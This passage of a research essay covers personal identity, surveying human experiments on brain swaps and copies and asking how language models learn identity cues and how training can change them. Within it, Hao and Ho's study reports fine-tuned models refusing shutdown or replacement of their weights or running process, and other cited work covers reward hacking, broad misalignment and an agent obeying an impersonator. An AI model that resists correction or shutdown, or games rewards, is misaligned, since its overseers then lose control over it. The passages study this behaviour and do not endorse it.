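In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 60.7% and other personality traits 51.8%, while desires, memories and perception each averaged around 40%. Ratings also depended on the kind of memory lost, and the two lowest-rated of the 62 items were forgetting how to ride a bicycle and forgetting time spent commuting to work.

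Taken at face value, these results show that people give the most weight to character, which is hard for networks to extract in any medium. The stories made character easy to judge by stating that Jim had lost his conscience. In ordinary life, people too have to infer character from conduct, which takes time.

### One traveller, two arrivals

Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 participants to imagine an accident during space travel that would split them into person A and person B. Each of five things went to only one of the two: the participant's body and appearance, personality, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. A random stranger of the same age and gender supplied whatever was missing, so if A had the participant's memories, B had the stranger's.

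In the first study, participants divided $100,000 in compensation between A and B before the split. In the second, they judged competing claims to an inheritance. The idea comes from Nozick's theory, under which we should care most about our closest continuer. Asking participants to divide money shows how much weight they give each cue without requiring them to state a theory. Most favoured whoever had the memories and personality, though the body and social relations also carried some weight.

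Many participants also said that the original person was both A and B, although one person can't be numerically identical to two. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. When Weaver and Turri told participants about a transporter accident that duplicated a traveller, the participants said the one traveller was in two places at once. Rips and colleagues found the same pattern with animals, and it persisted when they changed how they asked the question in several ways.

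The accident in Woike and colleagues' story creates A and B at the same moment, so neither has a better claim to be the traveller who carried on, whereas in Ana's case one woman does. The study's results therefore provide little evidence about how people would weigh an unbroken path against memories. They do show that people can answer "both", which none of the philosophical criteria described earlier allows.

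### "Changed" or "someone else"?

Critics doubt that most of these experiments measure numerical identity. Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, argue that designs like Nichols and Bruno's don't separate it adequately from resemblance. They tested this in Lithuanian, which has one phrase, *tas pats*, for being the same individual and another, *toks pats*, for being the same in kind. When the wording made the distinction explicit, participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. Berniūnas and Dranseika also point out that someone might stop counting as a person after a drastic change and still be the same individual.

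Starmans and Bloom make the same objection to the work on moral character. If Jim loses his conscience, his friends may say he's a different person, but they don't think his debts have lapsed or that he needs a new passport. The earlier result from Schwenkler and colleagues supports this, since nearly all their participants counted a man as one person before and after he turned cruel.

Two groups of researchers replied by asking about obligations. A debt stays with the person who owes it, however much he changes, so people who really believe that Jim is gone should not expect the patient to pay Jim's debts.

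Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had exchanged the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, whom the researchers call the partner. Both patients then lost either nothing, their memories or their moral conscience. Participants said which patient was their partner:

| What both patients lost | Partner's brain | Partner's body | Neither |
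|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Memories | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| Moral conscience | 51% | 9% | 40% |

Participants then learned that both patients would die without an injection, and that there was only enough for one. Most saved the patient with their partner's brain. But more participants chose to save neither when the patients had lost their consciences than in the other two conditions. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people's judgements track something like personal identity.

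A simpler explanation is that a patient without a conscience is dangerous, so people may be less willing to save them even if they're sure who it is. The results for memory loss also support this explanation. Participants who read about lost memories said "neither" more often than those who read about no loss (32% against 18%), but they were no more likely to let both patients die.

*Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that favours the critics. Its 289 participants read about a fundamentally good person, J, who took out a $10,000 loan and got a speeding ticket before a head injury. After surgery, J had either lost all moral conscience or forgotten how to swim. Participants thought that losing the conscience changed J much more, but 87% of all participants said that J still owed the loan, and 92% said that J still had to pay the ticket.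 These judgements were the same whichever loss they had read about. So when there is only one candidate, people who say "a different person" mostly seem to mean that the person has changed a lot.

People's answers diverged much more when there were two candidates. In a second experiment, surgeons exchanged the brains of two women, one of whom owed $2,000. Of the 257 participants who thought the debt still existed, 50% charged it entirely to the debtor's body, 21% entirely to her mind, and most of the others divided it in some way. A follow-up study with a larger, more representative sample asked several questions about a similar exchange between two men, one of them convicted of cheating on his taxes:

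| Question | Wholly the mind | Wholly the body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% |

The figures include only people who understood that memories would move with the brain, so confusion about that doesn't explain the split. Calling the operation a "body swap" instead of a "brain swap" had no consistent effect, but answers varied with the practical question, as the table shows.

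Protzko and colleagues also asked directly where John, one of the men, was after the exchange. Of the lawyers, accountants and bank managers in the study, 40% said he was where his body was, compared with 32% of other participants. The answers correlated at about 0.45 with judgements about who should pay his fine. So in these cases people's views about obligations reflect their views about who is who, which differ from person to person. The researchers suggest that the professionals may have preferred the body partly because it is easier to check.

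### Opposite verdicts in print

Philosophers also disagree about whether somebody survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked them this question in 2020. Its *Survey Results*, which cover 1,785 respondents, report that about 40% accepted or leaned towards death and about 35% towards survival.

Writing about copies and uploads is just as divided. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) quotes Parfit, who writes that some people believe the traveller's replica "would be me", while others believe it is "someone else, who has been made to be exactly like me". The paper proposes to settle by calculation whether uploading a mind kills its owner.

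*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) opposes the common belief that replacing a brain piece by piece preserves the person while scanning and copying it does not. If a replica built exactly where the old brain was would be the original person, and one built far away would be somebody new, then a replica at a distance in between might have to be a blend, perhaps 30% original and 70% new. But these replicas differ only in location, and the paper finds no evidence that identity depends on location in this way. It concludes that copying is no worse than gradual replacement. However, the argument shows only that the same verdict applies to every replica. Someone who thinks a person can't outlive their biological brain could reply that every replica is somebody new.

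Other authors decline to give a verdict or reject the question. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) presents a theory that predicts what a subject will experience next. The theory treats physically separate versions of the same present state of a self as equivalent for this prediction, but the paper warns that this doesn't make an uploaded copy literally the same person. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) calls thought experiments about transplanted and divided brains the best apparent arguments against identity over time, then dismisses them as inapplicable.

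Fiction writers also take positions on whether a person survives, often without argument. If a crew steps out of a transporter and carries on under the same names, the writer has assumed that they survived.

### What conflicting verdicts teach a model

This writing supplies the separating cases that ordinary photographs and biographies lack, at least for models trained on text. But the earlier calculation assumed that each separating case has a single right answer. The answers in this writing conflict, which changes what a model gains by learning a criterion.

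Suppose that half of the texts about a copied traveller treat the copy as the traveller and half as somebody else. A model that gives each verdict a probability of 50% needs 1 bit to encode each one. A model that applied a single criterion and gave its verdict a probability of 99% would need only 0.01 bits when the text matched that verdict but 6.6 bits when it didn't, an average of 3.3 bits. Training to predict text would therefore push the model away from the single criterion.

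Now suppose that the type of text indicates the verdict. Adventure stories treat the copy as the traveller 90% of the time and philosophical essays only 10% of the time, and there are equally many of each. A model that notices which type it is reading needs about 0.47 bits per verdict:

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

These proportions are invented, but the comparison holds whenever framing helps predict an author's conclusion. In that case, the compression account predicts that a model will learn which verdict goes with which kind of text before it learns to favour one verdict everywhere.

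Such a model could still understand the criteria. Knowing what the bodily view implies helps a model predict how an essay defending that view will continue. A model might learn several criteria this way, along with cues to which one an author holds, without having a settled criterion of its own. It might also learn less, because much of the literature retells a few famous cases. A model could remember the usual verdicts on Parfit's traveller without learning a rule that also applies to Ana.

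### Putting the cases to language models

Several people have given language models the PhilPapers questions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models. Most of them often agreed with each other even where philosophers tend to disagree. Freeborn warns that a model may be playing a role suggested by the prompt, and that its answers may shift under pressure in conversation. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports an informal test in which five models received the same prompt, which asked how they would answer "if you had opinions". Because the test used only one wording, it can't show whether a model's verdict would change under a different framing.

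In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt studied something closer to the prediction above, namely whether models that simulate individual philosophers reproduce the profession's disagreements. Real philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.071, while the variance of the simulated answers ranged from 0.020 to 0.040, depending on the model. The simulations understated how much philosophers disagree, whether or not the models had learned this.

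The models did respond strongly to who the speaker was supposed to be. Among real philosophers, specialists in the philosophy of biology were 11.4 percentage points more likely than others to favour a biological view of personal identity, a difference that could be due to chance. The models predicted an average difference of 43 points. They apparently turned a weak association into a stereotype, as we might expect if a model uses the type of author as a shortcut to the verdict.

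These results concern general views of identity. No study seems to have tested language models on cases of brain exchange, fission and surviving originals while varying the wording, as psychologists have done with people. Hao and Ho studied a separate matter, questions about a model's own copies.

Ana's case would make a good test. Researchers could present the same facts as a story that follows the copy, as a dispute over Ana's bank account, and as an abstract question about survival. They would ask which woman is Ana, include "both" and "neither" as options, and sample many answers to each version. A model with one criterion should give much the same answer every time, while one that had learned the framing would change its answer between versions.

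## Can training replace the cue a model has learned?

A developer who wants a model to rely on a different cue can add separating cases to the training data, in which the old cue gives the wrong answer. The developer can also train several predictors that agree on ordinary examples but disagree when the cues conflict, then have a person pick one. A third option is to state the right criterion in documents or dialogues used to train the model.

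### How many separating cases does a model need?

Varying the training data can change the cue a model uses. Training on people in different outfits made image models rely less on clothing, especially with the clothes-based adversarial loss, and training on varied biographies led a small language model to connect facts to a name. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how many separating cases a language model needed and how that number depended on its pretraining. The researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, whose training data they estimated at 30 billion words.

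They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", while sentences in the second class had neither, so the model could use either the surface feature ("the") or the grammatical one (the form of the main verb). Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical labels, from −1 if it always followed the surface feature to 1 if it always followed the grammar.

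There were 20 such tasks, each with about 10,000 training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues repeated them with separating cases in place of 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the sentences, or about 10, 30 or 100 cases:

| Words of pretraining | Separating cases at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
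| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way with none |

These numbers are far below the 9,800 cases in the earlier hypothetical calculation, which assumed a network without pretraining. Even the public model often followed the surface feature when it had no separating cases.

Most of the models could extract the grammatical features. When Warstadt and colleagues removed the surface feature as a clue, nearly all the models classified new sentences almost perfectly, although those with the least pretraining failed on two of the four grammatical features. Models needed much more pretraining to prefer a grammatical feature than to represent it. Likewise, a model might be able to extract someone's memories from a text but still use the name to identify the person.

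Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small share of separating cases can also redirect a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. The model had to assign crews to trading voyages, and it could either choose the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, an invented set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost.

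The researchers trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice. When the two rules later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew was the right answer reduced this to 13%. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This fell to 46% after training on 164 cases that favoured the Charter.

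The only conflicts in the fine-tuning data were those 164 cases, 2% of the total, and they all favoured the same rule. The other 8,028 examples gave the model no reason to prefer either rule, so the compression account would predict this result. A few hundred consistent verdicts about copied people might similarly outweigh millions of ordinary biographies. Consistency matters, though. When a tenth of the examples favoured each rule, both models' original preferences weakened. Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented setting.

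Researchers who study person recognition can generate separating cases by computer. *CCUP* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly 1.2 million generated images of 6,000 artificial people, with an average of 26.5 outfits each. Pretraining on these images improved two existing networks' recognition of real people who had changed clothes. But each artificial person keeps the same body, as in the real datasets. Cases like Ana's would separate the body from the mind, but whoever labelled them would first have to decide which woman is Ana.

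### Predictors that disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method, DivDis, that postpones the choice of cue until after most of the training. Suppose that every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can classify the photographs perfectly by either the animal or the background. DivDis tries to learn both rules, then uses a photograph such as a cow in the desert to choose between them.

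The network has a shared main part and several outputs, called heads, each of which learns its own rule. Besides labelled training examples, it needs unlabelled examples in which the cues sometimes conflict. The method works as follows:

1. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled examples.
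3. Keep the overall proportions of each head's answers close to a chosen value, so that no head gives the same answer every time.
4. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The second step minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each head gives its answer overall. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" half the time. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's. Heads that always disagree could still be using the same feature, with the second reversing the answer. If they agree on half of the images, their mutual information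 is 0. Minimising mutual information therefore encourages the heads to use different features, but rewarding disagreement alone would not.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. On the hardest group of test images, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Training a second network in the ordinary way helps little because it has the same simplicity bias as the first. On pictures that join a digit to a car or truck, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy while the other methods did no better than chance, and a single label was enough to identify the better head.

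DivDis doesn't always outperform other methods. On the hardest group in a standard set of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0%, while the best competing method scored 81.1%. The competing method's score fell to 40.6% when the researchers tuned its settings without group labels.

To apply DivDis to Ana, researchers could train a network to judge whether two records describe the same person. The labelled pairs would describe ordinary people, and the unlabelled pairs would include people with copies. Suppose that training produced three heads, which follow the name, the face and the memories. They would compare each woman with Ana before the scan as follows:

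| Woman | Name head | Face head | Memory head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | Same | Different | Same |
| The original | Different | Same | Same |

Two labels would be enough to choose a head. Someone who thinks only the original is Ana would select the face head, and someone who thinks both women are Ana would select the memory head. A philosopher who accepts the rule against branching would say that neither is Ana, but none of the heads gives that answer. A head that followed the causal path would give the same answers here as the face head.

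The unlabelled data would also need to contain many conflicts between the cues. If the face and memory heads disagreed about only one pair in a hundred, and each answered "same" half the time, their mutual information would be about 0.92 bits. DivDis would then penalise two reasonable rules for agreeing about ordinary people, and might push the heads towards stranger rules. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method that also trains its predictors to disagree on data unlike the training set. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) introduces a version that doesn't require a separate unlabelled set, but ordinary biographies would give it almost no conflicts between body and mind.

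In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) discuss the more general problem of safely extending a concept from a narrow training context to a wider one. They argue that the training data will not be sufficient. They call it "model splintering" when features or concepts shift as the world changes. A working version of the machine that copied Ana would splinter the concept of a person, because cues that had always agreed would begin to conflict.

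DivDis can help find such conflicts and reduce the number of labels needed to resolve them, but someone must still supply the labels. A person can label a cow in the desert just by looking at it, but labeling Ana's copy requires choosing a criterion of identity, and philosophers and the public disagree about which one to use.

### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho's experiment tested the third approach, which is to state a criterion. Their training dialogues used five definitions of a model's "I": its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each definition specified what counts as the same self, which changes it survives and when it ends. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on each definition separately, producing 25 versions. They excluded any dialogue that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

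They then told each version about a separate deployment with the same weights, memories, goal, preferences and tools, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself:

| What "I" refers to | "That deployment is me" (average) | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| No definition (before training) | Under 1% | 0–2% |
| Weights | 70% | 48–91% |
| Goal | 80% | 59–100% |
| Preferences | 83% | 65–100% |
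| Model family | 39% | 5–67% |
| Running process | 0% | 0% |

These answers mostly follow from the definitions. The other deployment has the same weights, goal and preferences but runs as a different process. The family definition is less clear-cut. Many models trained on it replied that both deployments belonged to one family and that the family was the self. The researchers counted this reply as a "no".

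The definitions also affected choices that the dialogues had never mentioned. The researchers proposed permanent changes to parts of each model's deployment and recorded how often it rejected them. These are averages of the rates for the five models:

| Proposed change | Before training | Trained to identify with that part | Trained on the other definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete the old ones | 53% | 71% | 24% |
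| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report that training raised the rejection rates by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points relative to the untrained models, but their rates for individual models give changes of 18, 32, 43, 0 and −6 points. The published gains are much closer to the differences between the last two columns. So the definitions did influence which changes the models rejected, but often by making them more likely to give up whatever they had learned was not "I". The untrained averages are also uncertain, because one model reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 answers about replacing its weights.

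Another scenario proposed shutting down the model and giving its work to a substitute. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time if the substitute was identical and 18% if it was unrelated. Untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. Models trained to identify with the running process usually refused either substitute, as expected if they applied that definition, since the process would end in both cases.

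Because the dialogues concerned only the models themselves, the results don't show that a stated criterion changes how a model recognises people. A model could learn that "I" means its weights while still identifying people by their names. The scenarios also stated which features the other deployment shared, so the models never had to work out from imperfect evidence whether two things were the same. Finally, the models made choices in written scenarios rather than taking real actions, and each version had only one small training run.

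### When statements and behaviour come apart

The trading-crew experiment provides the clearest evidence that training can change which rule a model follows without changing its answers about the rules. The 164 conflicting examples nearly eliminated Charter-following, but in conversation the model could still describe the Charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. Asking the model which rule it preferred would not have revealed the change. In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew.

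Documents that state a criterion can still affect behaviour. In the main experiment, identical fine-tuning examples led to opposite choices depending on which documents the model had learned from beforehand. The documents seem to matter most when the examples fit more than one answer. They can also reduce the effect of conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples, 2% of which contradicted the intended principles. In a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the model's rate was 31% if it had first learned from documents explaining those principles, and 65% if it hadn't.

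A model might express a stated value more often simply because it has read the documents. To find out whether the documents also change what a model learns from later examples, Baines and colleagues calculated

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly the model expresses the value after each kind of training. A positive result means that the combination has more effect than the two parts added together. In one version, documents connected a liking for cream cheese with a concern for affordability, and the later examples simply favoured cream cheese. A second version connected it with a liking for America. Across six models and both versions, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero.

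Jose and Stastny (2026) suggest in *Shallow Beliefs* why training on documents sometimes fails. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it in later training, which the documents should have prevented. In these experiments, documents could steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but not reliably when they had to override an existing one. Documents teaching a new criterion for personal identity would probably have to override existing associations, because pretraining text already connects people with their names, bodies and memories.

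Later training can also weaken the effect of documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in closely related tests, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) mentions early experiments in which models reliably stated a belief learned from documents but often didn't apply it in other tasks.

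*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models learned a false fact better when the training documents were consistent and supported it directly. The documents' realism and apparent credibility mattered much less. Existing writing about copied people is very inconsistent, so a developer who wanted to teach one criterion would probably need to write new documents.

For recognition, the evidence is strongest for separating cases, which have changed the cue networks use on new sentences and new photographs of people. DivDis can also change the cue, but only if one of its heads has learned the right rule and somebody selects that head. A stated criterion reliably changes a model's statements and sometimes its choices, but no study seems to have tested whether it changes how a model recognises people.

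Such a test could begin by fine-tuning a model on dialogues stating that a person is whoever has that person's memories. Researchers would then ask the model, without mentioning this criterion, to match message logs in which the account label points to one person and the remembered events point to another. They would fine-tune other copies of the model on logs in which the label ranges from uninformative to perfectly predictive, as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does with other shortcuts. If the dialogues changed the model's explanations but it still matched the logs by account label, it would have learned a definition without changing the cue it uses.

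## Does relying on a cue show what a model takes a person to be?

If a model labels Ana's copy as Ana because of her name, it is tempting to conclude that the model takes being Ana to consist in being called Ana. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Training favours the easiest cue that is sufficient for the training examples.
2. A cue-conflict test reveals which cue that is.
3. The cue that decides a model's answers is also its criterion of identity.
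4. So the model's person concept consists in that cue.

The step from cue to criterion is the weakest of the four and is easy to leave unstated. The steps before it also need qualifying.

### What a conflict test reveals

The experiments described so far support the claim about training only as a tendency. Networks sometimes rely on an easy cue that is not quite sufficient, such as the feature with 95% predictive power. They may also learn several cues at once, as the whole-body networks did with face and build.

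In a conflict test, the more prominent cue may win, a weakness that Burgert and colleagues pointed out in the dispute over texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports an example. The researchers took images in which shape and texture conflicted, made the background white, and gradually restored the texture there. As they restored it, a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose roughly linearly, although the network had not changed.

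Removing one cue at a time avoids the conflict, but the results are hard to compare if one removal does more damage than another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated the damage separately. Using simple image measurements, they calculated how far apart the categories were compared with the spread within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage is

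1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which removes texture, with a smooth distortion that disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues had concluded the opposite, but they disrupted shape by shuffling pieces of the image. Because the two studies disrupted shape differently, matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal.

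### Evidence or criterion?

Even if a model follows faces at every strength tested, it may use them only as evidence of who someone is. People recognise their friends by their faces, but they don't think that a friend who has had facial surgery is a different person. Fingerprints, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, are also only evidence of identity, even if a match is conclusive.

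The difference shows when someone learns that the evidence is misleading. By Bayes' rule, the odds that two appearances belong to one person are

odds after seeing the face = odds before × P(face | same person) / P(face | different person)

Suppose an unfamiliar face is normally 1,000 times less likely on a friend than on a stranger, so seeing one divides the odds that the person is your friend by 1,000. After news of the surgery, an unfamiliar face is about as likely on the friend as on a stranger, so it hardly affects the odds, and the judgment depends on voice and memories. For someone who used the face as the criterion of identity, the same news would explain how the friend had ceased to exist. An ordinary conflict test cannot distinguish treating the face as evidence from treating it as the criterion, but repeating the test with the news added might.

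Research on psychological essentialism, the belief that a category has a hidden reality behind its appearances, shows that people's concept of a category can include more than the cues they use to identify its members. Gelman's *Childhood Essentialism* describes this hidden essence as a placeholder, because people assume that something inside makes a tiger a tiger without necessarily knowing what it is. By four or five, children tend to say that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. Yet when young children sort things themselves, they typically go by shape and other superficial features. A researcher who studied only their sorting might wrongly conclude that they think an animal's shape determines what kind of animal it is.

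Essentialism in this sense concerns kinds, not individuals. Molouki and Bartels (2017) contrast a skunk's genes, which most people treat as essential, with its stripe, which it could lose and still be a skunk. They treat whether a particular skunk is the same skunk as a separate line of research. But a concept of an individual could have a similar structure. Someone might believe that something makes Ana the person she is, and treat her name and face as signs of it, without having a view on whether it is her body or her mind. That person would distinguish every surface cue from what makes her Ana, but their concept wouldn't determine whether the copy is the same person.

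Language models have given essentialist answers too. In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues gave models stories in which an object changes. The models' answers depended most on the object's purpose, then on what it was made of, and least on its appearance. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged that a raccoon that looked exactly like a skunk was still a raccoon, but accepted that a coffeepot could become a bird feeder. The paper warns that such questions may have appeared in the training data, so GPT-4 may have been repeating answers from it.

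### What a name refers to

The philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names gives another reason to separate a cue from what it indicates. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that, on this account, we can refer to Shakespeare partly because a chain of speakers links our use of the name to the poet, so even someone who knows almost nothing about him can refer to him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a language model's words may refer in the same way, through the history of its training text, even if it has no access to that history. A model could therefore use Ana's name to retrieve everything it knows about her, while "Ana" in its output refers to a particular woman and not to whoever has that name.

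Kripke added the condition that a speaker must intend to refer to the same thing as earlier users of the name, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains. The condition deals with reused names. If someone calls a dog Napoleon, the name's history leads back to the emperor, but it now refers to the dog. With Ana's copy, it is unclear whether she has kept an old name or started a new use of it. It is also disputed whether a language model can have the required intention, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions against making the conditions for reference trivial.

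Even if a model's names refer, this reveals little about its concept of a person. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that a program can produce meaningful words just by copying long passages from its source texts. Such a program could refer to Shakespeare without being able to judge whether two records describe the same man. Kripke's account therefore shows that using a name doesn't make it a criterion of personal identity, but the account doesn't supply another criterion.

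### When nothing can overrule the cue

Some systems have only the cue to identify people by. A lock that opens when a face matches a stored photograph, for example, cannot use the information that someone has had facial surgery. The face alone determines who gets in, and calling it "mere evidence" doesn't change what the lock does. The same is true of a re-identification network that matches people by their coats. If a person concept is whatever makes a system treat two appearances as the same person, the cue is nearly the whole concept in these systems.

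This reply is enough to predict what the lock will do. But it doesn't show that the lock takes people to be faces, because nothing in the lock distinguishes being a particular person from looking like that person. Its owner does make that distinction, and will consider it a mistake if the lock opens for a twin.

Agents built on language models can often use additional information. The agent that obeyed a stranger who used its owner's display name had resisted the same trick when it could compare user IDs, so other evidence could outweigh the name.

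### Simple in which language?

The claim that training favours the simplest cue raises another problem, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe something. In polar coordinates, which give a point's distance r and direction θ from the origin, a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin is r = 1. In ordinary coordinates it is x² + y² = 1. But the vertical line x = 1 has a more complicated equation in polar coordinates, r = 1/cos θ.

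Description lengths have the same property. For two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the shortest descriptions of any rule satisfy

|L_A(rule) − L_B(rule)| ≤ c

where c is long enough to cover a program that translates from either language to the other. It is the same for every rule. With enough data, a more accurate rule therefore wins in either language. But for rules that agree on every training example, such as a bodily and a psychological rule learned from ordinary people, the choice of language can determine which one wins however much data there is.

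Suppose two networks learn from the same records, which include faces and life events. To take invented figures, the face rule might take 5,000 further bits and the life-event rule 50,000 for a network pretrained on photographs. For one pretrained on biographies, the figures might be reversed. The two networks would then give different answers about Ana's copy, though neither rule is simpler in itself.

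Some evidence fits this view. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shapes, ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65% of its accuracy, far more than the standard ResNet-50. They also found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. How well each cue predicts the label also differs between these fields, so what is simple for a model to learn is only one possible explanation. Even so, a prediction about the "easiest" cue has to specify the network and its earlier training.

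### Information that a model does not use

Probing a model's activations does not necessarily avoid the problems with conflict tests. Even if a probe can decode someone's memories from the activations, the model may not identify people by their memories. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that the model never uses.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It computes three intermediate values:

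h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k

The output is h₂ alone. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ to 100 leaves the output at 9.

Trained networks show similar mismatches. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts shapes. In its last layers, probes could predict the total with over 90% accuracy from the activations for parts of the image containing objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes predicted the total poorly from the activations for the same parts, yet replacing them did change the answer. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a model ignores a cue.

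*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of features in the language model Gemma-2-9B. One set contributed most to a probe for true and false statements, and the model's own answers were most sensitive to the other. Only about 12% of the top features were in both sets. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally many features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. A probe for "same person" could similarly use many features that have little influence on how the model treats people.

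### One model, several cues

A model might also use one cue to recognise people, another to reason about them and a third to decide how to act. It would then have no single concept of a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between defining concepts and applying them. Seven models, all now old, defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified roughly 27% of examples (a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). A model might likewise define personal identity in terms of memory and still sort records by name.

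Statements and actions can diverge too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid containing walls and a locked door. In three failures that they chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. They define the belief-action gap as the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs:

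gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

This helps to distinguish a second criterion from ordinary caution. Suppose a bank agent is 80% sure that a caller is Ana. Releasing Ana's savings is worth 1 if the caller is Ana and −10 if she isn't, and refusing is worth 0. Releasing the money has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so refusing is better. An agent that says "this is probably Ana" and refuses therefore has a gap of 0, while one that releases the money has a gap of 1.2.

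Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap in the grid from 0.467 to 0.268. The exact sizes are uncertain because Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's values from its choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning.

Using different cues for different purposes is not always a fault. In the brain-exchange experiments of Protzko and colleagues, people's answers depended on whether the question was about a fine, a prison sentence or a spouse. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal that the right way to count language models also varies with the context. A model whose answers vary like this may have learned several practical concepts from people who use them.

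### A test of recognition, judgement and action

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving a model the same separating cases in three tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI clones of people's personalities. It divides "is this the same person?" into three questions, each with protocols that specify how long and deep the interaction should be and who judges it.
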